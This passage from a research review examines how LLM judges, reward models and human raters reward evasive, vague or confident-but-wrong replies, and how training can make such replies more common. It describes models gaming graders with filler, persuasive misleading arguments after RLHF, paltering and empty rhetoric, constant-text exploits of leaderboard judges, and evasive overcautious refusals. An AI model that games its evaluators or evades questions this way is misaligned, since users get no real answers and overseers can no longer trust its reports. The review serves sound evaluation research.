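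These results are good evidence that judges can prefer vague text to specific text, but several things limit how far they apply to evasion. The questions are broad, so there is often no single fact that a reply must contain, and some of the vague replies are probably poor answers rather than non-answers. The vague reply in the published example is also laid out under headings. The reward models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of the pairs that tested it, so part of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The three raters for this feature had co-written the paper, because the questions needed expertise, and they presumably recognized which replies were meant to be vague. They agreed unanimously on about 57% of the pairs that had a clear majority. The experiment used 100 standalone English questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not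 hold for current judges. GPT-4o wrote the replies on instruction, so the experiment also doesn't measure how many points any working chatbot has gained by being vague.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to fix the reward models. In the models' original training data, each question has a preferred reply and a rejected one. The researchers selected pairs in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to make it vague, and trained the models further on the new pairs to teach them to score vague replies lower. They used 1,000 pairs for vagueness and did the same for the other features.

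| Measure | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miscalibration, all five features | 39.4% | 32.5% | −6.9 |
| Average gap between model and human skew | 20.5 points | 10.0 points | −10.5 |
| Skew toward vague replies | about 61% | about 31% | −29.8 |
| Miscalibration on vagueness | above 50% | about 23 points lower | −22.7 |

Miscalibration fell more for vagueness than for any other feature. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 9 to 36 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Miscalibration rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, but well within the noise. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

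However, the same rewriting instructions produced the vague replies in both the training data and the test, so the models may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of being vague, with its headings and "multifaceted" subjects. A better test would use evasive replies from other models or from people. The training pairs also never set a vague reply against a wrong one, so they don't directly teach the reward model which is worse. Finally, the repair requires retraining, which most people who use a commercial model as a judge cannot do.

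### Diagnosing a planted evasion

RankJudge is closer to real dialogue and uses much newer judges. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant, both based on the same document: a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw, in one of the assistant's turns, and the other has none. GPT-5.5 wrote the two separately, so a judge cannot find the flaw just by looking for the one passage that differs.

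The flaw is one of seven types: contradicting an earlier turn, evasion, burying the answer in confusing text, inventing an answer, forgetting an instruction, failing to ask for clarification, and refusing unnecessarily. An evasive reply looks thorough but does not give the user what they asked for. It can cite exact figures for minor points while staying vague on the main one, or deflect to related material. Under the instructions, it should look reasonable to someone skimming.

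A judge gets credit for a pair only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Automatic checks removed conversations where the flaw did not match the plan or where other claims lacked support in the document. Tang and colleagues also dropped pairs on which every judge gave the same verdict, some pairs they found unclear, and the hardest 5%, the most likely to have wrong labels. This left 652 of 1,200 pairs, including 108 with evasion.

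They estimated the skill of 21 judges and the difficulty of every pair together on one scale. If a judge has strength θⱼ and a pair has strength θ_q, the probability that the judge gets full credit is θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q). They report the strengths as Elo ratings, where a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, last with 762.

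| Type of flaw | Median difficulty of its pairs |
|---|---|
| Failing to ask for clarification | 1525 |
| Burying the answer in a muddle | 1475 |
| Evasion | between 849 and 1475 |
| Inventing an answer | 849 |
| Refusing unnecessarily | 849 |

Evasion is harder to diagnose than an open refusal or an invented answer, but easier than a missing clarifying question. An open refusal is easy to spot, and a judge can check an invented answer against the document. At the top of the difficulty range for evasion, the formula still gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 94% chance of fully diagnosing a typical pair, while even at the bottom it gives gpt-oss-20b only 38%. Few evasion pairs were extremely hard. Removing the hardest 5% of all pairs excluded 3 of 111 evasion pairs, compared with 23 of 126 pairs where the assistant should have asked for clarification.

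Weak judges named evasion as the flaw far too often. It was the true flaw in about 17% of pairs, but the lowest-ranked judges named it in up to about 58%, which is 41.6 percentage points too often. At that rate, at most 28% of those diagnoses can have been right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type of flaw. The weakest judges often applied the evasion label to unnecessary refusals, which are open non-answers. A developer who used such a judge to count evasive replies would get a number that mostly reflected other problems.

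This result is compatible with the finding that judges favor vague replies, because the tasks differ. RankJudge requires the judge to name a flaw and lists evasion as an option. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* only had judges pick the better reply, without prompting them to look for evasion. A judge can readily choose "evasion" when required to name a flaw and still overlook it in normal grading. RankJudge does not measure how often that happens.

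Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation in 100 of the pairs on its own, from 1 to 10, and compared the results with pairwise choice. The two methods ranked the judges similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher than the flawed ones on average. For the weakest three judges, the difference was less than 1 point, so a conversation could lose very few points for an evasive turn.

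They conclude that pairwise choice is better for telling strong judges from weak ones, while Tripathi and colleagues found it more easily swayed by tone. Both can be true, because a direct comparison draws attention to any difference between two replies, whether or not it matters. Pairwise choice should help catch evasion when one of the replies answers the question, because the judge can see what the evasive reply lacks, but not when both replies are evasive. The 100-pair comparison mixed all seven flaws, so it doesn't settle which method is better for detecting evasion.

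Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh as a judge, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues tried prompting Opus with hints about the categories, explicit comparison, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning, but none of these brought it up to Sonnet's accuracy. They advise changing the judge rather than the prompt. This advice applies to rewording a prompt that asks for the same overall judgment. Fox and colleagues also gained little from rewording, but they improved detection by splitting the judgment into separate checks.

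RankJudge has its own bias, since GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations and also came second as a judge. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first and the order of the other judges hardly changed. In both cases a model produced the evasions on request, so they may be more or less obvious than unprompted ones.

### Penalties for honest doubt

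LLM judges mostly penalize replies that express doubt, so they don't simply favor noncommittal ones. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER, which adds phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing what they claim. In the main part of the test, judges mark an answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer, so the added phrase should make no difference.

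The table gives the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted, with and without expressions of doubt.

| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, with doubt | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
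| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer answers of both kinds when the answers expressed doubt, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on those expressing doubt, though they graded only 100 questions.

The penalty for expressing doubt reversed a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of direct comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to only the stronger model's replies, it won 22.8%. The same judge had handled doubt well when grading a single reply against a reference answer, so the harm depended on the evaluation format as well as the judge.

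Some of the added phrases are misleading. One example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives a definite answer. A judge that reads this reply as an abstention is wrong, but the error is understandable given the opening.

These judges are now old, but more recent work finds the same tendency in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of doubt to answers and found that the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the one expressing doubt. Between two wrong answers, every reward model preferred the one that expressed no doubt. A good grader should do the opposite, because a wrong answer does less harm if it warns the user.

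Judges can penalize doubt and reward vagueness because a reply can have one without the other. "I'm not certain, but I think it is 16" expresses doubt but gives the requested number. The paragraph about Austrian democracy never gives the number, yet it expresses no doubt, since every sentence in it is true and could be stated with complete confidence. A judge that relies on how assured and thorough a reply sounds will mark down the first and overrate the second. Penalizing doubt only requires detecting a few words, whereas penalizing vagueness requires detecting that the requested information is missing.

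This explanation fits the results, though no experiment here compared an honest "I am not sure" with vague prose under the same judge. If it is right, a model could raise its score by removing expressions of doubt or by replacing an uncertain answer with confident generalities. Telling a judge to be stricter about uncertainty would then strengthen the incentive to evade.

### What a reference answer changes

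A reference answer spares the judge from working out what the reply should contain, and this seems to remove most of the advantage of vague replies. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B answer 3,565 exam questions from the test sets MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, in a form without answer options. Each model first answered normally in three or four sentences. It then tried three ways of impressing the grader:

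- writing 10–15 sentences
- being vague and mentioning several possible answers when unsure
- giving the correct answer first and a conflicting one later, with the answer options in view

Four small models then graded the replies against the reference answer. The researchers report that the normal replies had the higher average score in every comparison except some with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest grader, on GPQA Diamond. They had expected the longer replies and the vaguer replies to score higher. When the graders marked GPQA Diamond replies only as right or wrong, making a reply vaguer turned a fail into a pass in at most 9% of cases.

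The result is weaker evidence that the graders can spot vagueness than it first appears. The instructions for the vague condition put gaming the grader ahead of accuracy, so the models probably missed some questions they could have answered correctly. Those misses alone may explain a lower average. For evasion, it matters more whether vagueness raises a model's score on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

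Partial credit made such gains more common. When the graders could give any score from 0 to 1, the vague reply beat the normal one on 13–49% of the GPQA questions, depending on the grader, the model and the subject. GPT-4.1 mini still scored lower on average when it was vague, because more of its normal answers were correct. But Qwen2.5 7B, the weaker model, scored higher on average when it was vague in seven of eight comparisons. The gains were at most 0.22 standard deviations, and each comparison covered only about 100 questions. Still, they suggest that a weak model can score higher by being vague if the grader gives credit for being roughly in the right area. Such gains are much less likely when a question has one definite answer and the grader marks replies right or wrong against a reference.

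Other research also suggests that false passes are rare when the judge has a reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human graders on legal questions in Korean. The judge sometimes accepted a generic answer that lacked a required name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, while the human graders marked it down. But it wrongly accepted answers of any kind in only 0.9% of cases. It wrongly rejected answers in 10.8%, often because a reply was more detailed than a short reference answer. Adding reference answers may therefore replace some false passes with false failures, unless the references list every acceptable answer.

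Giving judges a reference answer also does little to stop them from penalizing replies that sound unsure. In EMBER's main test, the judges were given the correct answer, but GPT-4o still rejected many correct replies because they expressed uncertainty.

LLM judges have sometimes given high scores to replies with no relevant content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) describes a program that returned the same text to every request and won 86.5% of comparisons on a popular leaderboard. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports that some judges accept nearly empty replies as correct. The program's designers wrote its constant text to exploit the judge's instructions. A person would see at once that the text answered nothing, and a developer can often block it by changing the grading prompt or filtering such text. Ordinary evasion contains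 nothing unusual to filter, can arise without any knowledge of the judge, and may look acceptable to a human reader too.

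## What human raters miss

In experiments, listeners often don't notice when a reply fails to answer the question. Human verdicts may therefore be a poor standard for testing how well LLM judges detect evasion.

### Listeners who forget the question

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) played people a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The question was about health care for some people and illegal drug use for others, so only the first group heard the speaker answer it. Afterwards, everyone picked the question they thought the speaker had been asked from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

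The table shows how many people picked the right question. The 89% comes from subtracting the other two groups from the experiment's total.

| Experiment | Listeners' situation | Speaker answered the question | Speaker answered a similar question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (333 people) | No particular aim | 88% | 39% |
| 1 | Judging whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| 1 | Checking whether the speakers answered | about 89% | 69% |
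| 2 (243 people) | Sound only | 82% | 54% |
| 3 (275 people) | Rating the speakers after the clip | 84% | 67% |
| 4 (288 people) | Question not on screen during the answer | 85% | 39% |
| 4 | Question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% |

People forgot the question much more often when the speaker had answered a similar one instead. In the first experiment, 40% of those who heard the drug question said it had been about health care, apparently because the answer had replaced the question in their memory. The answer was unambiguous, since 94% of the 48 other people who read it on its own matched it to the health-care question.

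Listeners who were thinking about whether they liked the speakers did no better than guessing, and those with no particular aim did not do reliably better. Rogers and Norton take this as a sign that people judge the speaker by default. Telling listeners to check whether the speakers answered raised recall to 69%, and leaving the question on screen raised it to 88%.

A question less similar to the one the speaker answered was harder to dodge. In the second experiment, a third group heard a question about the War on Terror before the health-care answer, and 70% remembered it. This group also rated the speaker lower, at an average of 2.75 on a six-point scale combining trust, liking, honesty and capability, compared with 3.28 after the drug question and 3.46 after the health-care question. The last two scores don't differ reliably, so answering a similar question lowered the speaker's rating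 little or not at all. Hesitation lowered it more. In the third experiment, adding pauses and "um"s to the proper answer reduced its score from 3.31 to 2.78, below the 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question.

Recall is only a proxy for noticing a dodge, because someone could remember the drug question and still accept the health-care answer as relevant. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Recall for the same clip was 39% in two experiments and 67% in another.

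### Readers with the text in front of them

Raters of model replies are usually better placed than these listeners because they can reread the question and the reply. Forgetting the question should matter mainly in long conversations, where it may be several screens up.

But language models do produce the kind of near miss that worked in the debate. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that when models took no side on opinions from a Reddit forum, they often discussed only the least contested part of a post. When a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and mentioned hostile comments online, models replied that online discussions can become heated and did not address the accusation.

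Readers can also overlook a point that is stated in the text. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese read model replies to a student. The student had repeated a false statement and wanted search terms for studying it. Participants listed three search terms they would use, and rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading. Replies to requests like this averaged 47 lines, and any correction took up only two or three.

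English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after a reply that said outright it was wrong, and 28.7% of the time after a reply that only hinted at this, for example by calling it an oversimplification. The German figures were similar, at 43.8% and 28.6%. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that mixed affirmation with hints reliably changed the ratings, though each group in the study was small.

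Some of these readers may have seen the correction and not believed it. But they were looking for search terms, just as the listeners were judging the speakers, and people focused on another task may not check what an evaluator cares about.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that stands in for raters' approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They had people grade the work of small models before and after RLHF, on 250 questions from each of two test sets.

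In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters saw the question, the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

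The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

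Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. With the first QuALITY reward, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Their comments suggest this was because the model's arguments for wrong answers became more coherent and its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, those arguments were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence.

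The three-minute time limit probably contributed. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters used all the time they had, but they could check only parts of the passage and presumably relied on how the argument sounded.

Wen and colleagues measured persuasive wrong answers, not evasion. Every QuALITY reply was supposed to name one of two answers, so there was no room to avoid the question. Catching a wrong answer requires checking a claim against the source, whereas catching an evasion requires noticing that the claim is missing, which may be much easier in a short reply. The results show that giving raters the source is not enough if they have no time to read it, and that approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Evasion might raise approval in the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

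There is also doubt about whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code from Wen's team and reported serious problems. The QuALITY reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received passages cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended withholding the passage from the reward models by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either, but those judges had other aids.

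Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When the passages were still cut short, the newer model learned little, but the reward had already stopped rising at the expense of accuracy. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human ratings. The raters in the original study did accept more of the trained models' mistakes, but that study is weak evidence about how often normal training causes this.

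### Why raters don't simply like vagueness

Human raters do not favor all noncommittal text. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take effort to check. Workers agreed closely on which texts were refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on which contained factual errors (0.64).

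In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Workers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts and gave the cautious texts the lowest quality ratings. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than normal ones, while the researchers' own check found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the texts, but this can't show which influenced the other.

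Some of the low ratings may have been fair. The cautious instruction was to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, which could make a text less useful as well as less assertive. It also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though the main comparisons excluded refusals.

These results suggest that human raters, like LLM judges, reward confidence, so confident filler could escape the penalty they give to honest doubt. However, when the expert raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment compared a specific reply with a vague one, they mostly chose the specific one. Crowd workers rated most of GenericBot's empty replies as sensible, but only because they were asked whether the replies made sense.

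Hosking and colleagues also planted texts that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated these below the text shown beside them more than 97% of the time. This fits the result for the War on Terror question, where most listeners noticed when the answer was on a completely different subject. Workers also marked the misplaced texts as factually wrong more often, even though a text's facts don't depend on the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their other judgments, and the good impression left by a fluent evasion could do the same.

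### How people rate hedging, abstention and vagueness

Recent studies compare more kinds of model reply, though few include evasion. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 replies to TruthfulQA questions. Some replies were correct and others were deliberately wrong. For 478 people, two or four of the replies said that the AI was unable to answer, and about half of these people also saw a reason. Nahar and colleagues call these replies refusals, but they are closer to abstentions because any reason given was that information was missing or conflicting.

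On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for wrong answers and 1.2 for unexplained abstentions. People had some sense of which answers were wrong, rating their accuracy at about 3.1, compared with 3.9 for correct answers, but they were still much more satisfied with a wrong answer than with none. When there were two abstentions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them to 1.9. When there were four, satisfaction reached only 1.4, which was not a reliable improvement.

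However, participants' opinions of the AI system as a whole did not differ reliably between groups. Ratings of single replies, which developers usually average or train on, may therefore exaggerate how much people mind an assistant that sometimes abstains.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing evasion directly. They had 480 people rate replies to requests, such as one for classic jokes, that could be harmless or harmful depending on the user's motive. Each participant imagined an assigned motive and rated eight replies on seven-point scales. The evasive replies, which they call partial compliance, looked cooperative but were deliberately vague or incomplete and contained no explicit refusal.

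People rated full answers highest. On measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, the evasive replies lost less than half as many points as flat refusals. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested another topic fell in between.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to withhold dangerous details without annoying users. For an ordinary question, the same preference would reward a model for disguising a non-answer. The experiment can't show how strong that reward would be, because the requests were sensitive, the participants were playing a role, and the replies included no wrong answers or plain admissions of ignorance for comparison. Reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the types of refusal, whereas those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague replies. The two experiments used different reward models and requests, and only one compared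 vague replies with refusals.

A hedged reply that still answers the question can help users even though it makes the AI seem less confident. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared plain and hedged descriptions from an AI in a task where people accepted or rejected moves on a board. Hedging lowered the AI's perceived confidence by 27.3 points. It also lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). A second form of hedging, which the paper calls self-hedged, lowered perceived confidence about as much, but people accepted wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often than with the first form. Raters who scored only how confident a reply sounds would not distinguish the more useful hedges from the less useful ones.

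Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2024, according to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026). When a model hedged in the first person, people had less confidence in what it told them but got more questions right themselves. People may value openly stated uncertainty more when mistakes have serious consequences. In interviews for *Learning from AVA* (2026), policy and development professionals mostly preferred an explicit "I do not know" to speculation in high-stakes work, though that response left them without the information they needed.

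None of these studies had people rate an evasion, an abstention and a wrong answer to the same ordinary question. Open non-answers came last in both Nahar's and Zheng's experiments, so evasion probably gets better ratings than honest abstention. Whether it also gets better ratings than a wrong answer is unknown.

### Designing the rating task

These results suggest several changes to how people rate replies. The evidence for two of them comes from listeners, and the rest are inferences.

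| Change | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the question beside the reply | Recall of the question rose from 39% to 88% | Tested on listeners' memory, not on ratings of model replies |
| Tell raters to check whether the reply answers | Recall rose from 39% to 69% | Tested on listeners' memory, not on ratings of model replies |
| Ask what the answer was before asking for a score | The same instruction to check for an answer | Inferred |
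| Give raters the source or a reference answer | Raters with the full passage still accepted many wrong answers | Inferred, and unlikely to work without enough time |
| Allow enough time | Raters made many mistakes under a three-minute limit, but nobody varied the limit | Inferred |
| Score answering, accuracy and satisfaction separately | People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions | Inferred |

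Raters should see the exact question. During debates, broadcasters sometimes display a vague summary of the question, such as "the economy", and Rogers and Norton expected that this could make dodging easier. In a long conversation, the rating page could repeat the user's last question and any earlier details needed to understand it.

Asking raters to write down the answer first makes an omission visible. If the form has a box labelled "Voting age given in the reply", a rater who has just read the paragraph about Austrian democracy has nothing to put in it. A yes-or-no question such as "Did the reply answer?" is quicker, but a good overall impression could more easily influence the rater's choice. One rater could fill in the box and another could give the score, so that neither judgment affects the other. For a question about reasons or opinions, the rater could summarize the answer in one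 sentence. Raters would still disagree about some implicit answers, as the people labelling political interviews did.

Some current protocols already check for missing or evasive answers. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), annotators saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. They split the question into parts, marked each part correct, partly correct, missing or wrong, and scored the answer from 1 to 10. *ragR* (2026) uses a three-level relevance scale that gives 0 to replies that are "too vague or evasive". Neither project tested whether its instructions catch more evasion than a plain quality scale does. The ragR scale also gives 0 to any reply that fails to address the question, so an honest "I don't know" could get the same score as an evasion. A separate label for openly acknowledged non-answers would avoid this.

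Giving raters more time is expensive, especially when the source is long. A short reference answer or a marked passage would reduce the reading, but someone has to prepare it, and it may leave out other acceptable answers. Raters can probably notice that a reply contains no answer faster than they can verify an answer, so a developer could have them check every reply for an answer and verify only a sample of the answers.

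Developers can also measure how often their own raters miss evasion. The misplaced texts that Hosking and colleagues planted were easy to spot because they were about something else. For a harder test, developers could remove the requested information from good replies while keeping the topic, length and tone. If raters give passing scores to 30 of 100 such replies, their verdicts are a poor standard for testing an LLM judge on evasion, because a judge that agreed with them perfectly would also pass those 30 replies.

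## How training produces evasive replies

Whether training on grades makes a model evasive depends on what the grader gives for a right answer, a wrong answer and filler.

### When filler pays

Suppose a grader gives 8 points for a right answer, 2 for a wrong one and 6 for filler. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

which is more than 6 only when p is above 2/3. A model that is 90% likely to be right earns 7.4 by answering, so filler would cost it points. At 40% it earns 4.4, and filler would gain it 1.6. In general, filler pays better whenever p is below

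(filler score − wrong score) / (right score − wrong score)

If filler earned only 3 points, this threshold would drop to 1/6. If an honest "I don't know" scores 2, the same as a wrong answer, it earns fewer points than filler at any value of p.

The table shows how quickly this difference can make filler more frequent over repeated updates, for a model that starts with 5% filler. In this simplified version of training, each update multiplies the odds of filler versus an attempt by e^(0.5 × g), where g is filler's average advantage in points and 0.5 is the step size.

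| Updates | Hard question (p = 0.4) | Easy question (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 21% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 86% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 99% | under 0.01% |

The model learns to treat hard and easy questions differently only if it can tell them apart. If it can't, what it learns depends on its overall accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time would learn to attempt every question, while one that is right half the time would learn to give filler even when it knew the answer. Developers also usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which would stop the drift earlier.

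The scores in this example are invented, but reward models' preference for vague replies over specific ones suggests that some real graders score filler too highly. The updates can only reinforce replies that the model already writes sometimes.

### Generic replies in early chatbots

Chatbots gave empty replies even before developers trained them on grades. The neural chatbots of the mid-2010s learned from recorded conversations. Training raised p(T|S), the probability of the actual reply T given the message S, and the chatbot then searched for the most probable reply. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) showed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that this method favors replies that fit almost any message.

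One chatbot learned from 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero is more probable). "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. "I don't know" was also the top reply to "What is your name?", well ahead of "My name is Robert".

Only 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contain "I don't know", but any one specific reply is usually rarer. Suppose 4% of people who are asked their age say "I don't know", and the other 96% are spread evenly over 60 ages. Each age has a probability of 1.6%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply even though nearly everyone gave an age. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) gives the same explanation, that informative replies vary while dull ones are all alike.

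Li and colleagues' remedy was to choose the reply with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The second term penalizes replies that are probable whatever the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This method changes how the chatbot chooses its reply, not how it is trained. On Twitter conversations, a related version raised the number of distinct word pairs per word of output from 0.107 to 0.270. It also raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22.

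Neither measure checks whether a reply answers the message. "My name is Robert" is more specific than "I don't know", but a chatbot trained on film subtitles has no name, so the specific reply is made up. Penalizing generic replies can therefore lead a chatbot to state falsehoods confidently.

Current language models also begin by learning to predict human text, which contains plenty of filler. This probably causes fewer empty replies than it used to, because models now normally sample their words instead of searching for the most probable reply. But it still produces some, which later training can make more common.

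### Evasiveness from harmlessness ratings

Human ratings were a second cause of evasive replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons that researchers at Anthropic collected from crowd workers. Workers asking for help picked the more helpful of two replies. Workers trying to provoke the model into harmful behavior picked the more harmful reply, and training then favored the other one.

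Under the second procedure, a reply only has to be less harmful than the alternative. A refusal or an empty remark nearly always meets that standard, so the comparisons teach the model little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that collecting data this way was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. They also measured how far the two goals conflict. Preference models, their name for reward models, did much worse than chance on one set of comparisons after training mainly on the other, but models trained on a mixture could handle both.

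*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's next paper, links evasiveness to training. It reports that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Anthropic's researchers attribute this to the crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful messages. They did not test this explanation by retraining the assistant on ratings that punished evasiveness. They also use "evasive" to cover plain refusals, in which the assistant openly declines to answer.

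Developers designed Constitutional AI to produce an assistant that is harmless without being evasive. The method replaces human ratings of harmlessness with about ten written principles. A model replies to a harmful request, criticizes its reply using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten replies. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of replies. Developers combine its choices with human ratings of helpfulness to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

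In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the first reply recommends an app. The rewritten reply advises against hacking, explaining that it would invade the neighbor's privacy and could lead to legal trouble. This reply withholds the requested information without avoiding the subject.

Crowd workers preferred the new assistant to the ones trained on human harmlessness ratings, but for this comparison they were told to choose the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The "harmlessness" scores therefore measure evasiveness as well as harm, and part of the new assistant's lead may come from the change in instructions. The earlier assistants might have been less evasive if Anthropic had used the same instruction when collecting the original ratings.

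### Machine Bullshit

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured empty and misleading language before and after RLHF. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The models were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, checked replies for four features on three benchmarks:

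- Marketplace has 1,200 shopping conversations. The assistant sees some or all of the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices.
- BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios in which 100 different assistants, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser, answer six types of question.
- Political Neutrality covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

The last three columns show how much more common each feature became after RLHF, apparently in percentage points.

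| Feature | Definition | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive text without substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving things out | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm statement | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

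At the same time, the share of Marketplace replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

The four features overlap only partly with evasion. Empty rhetoric is the closest to filler. In one conversation, a customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED display. Before RLHF, the assistant said that two listings did not specify the panel type. After RLHF, it said that those two "could potentially deliver" better picture quality, without saying whether they were OLED. But empty rhetoric is not always evasive, because a reply can answer the question and then add a sales pitch.

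Paltering is deflection if the true statements concern a different point, but it can also be an answer that omits a drawback. Liang and colleagues connect only paltering with what earlier writers called "evasive bullshit". An unverified claim usually answers the question, so it is usually a case of false confidence. For example, when a customer asked which microwaves had a quick-start button, the trained assistant said all three did, although one listing didn't mention the button.

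Weasel words are the hardest category to interpret. The judge's instructions list "might", "could" and "some" as signs of them, so the judge could flag "It might be 16, but I'm not certain" even though that reply answers the question and expresses honest doubt. None of the four definitions depends on whether the reply contained the requested information.

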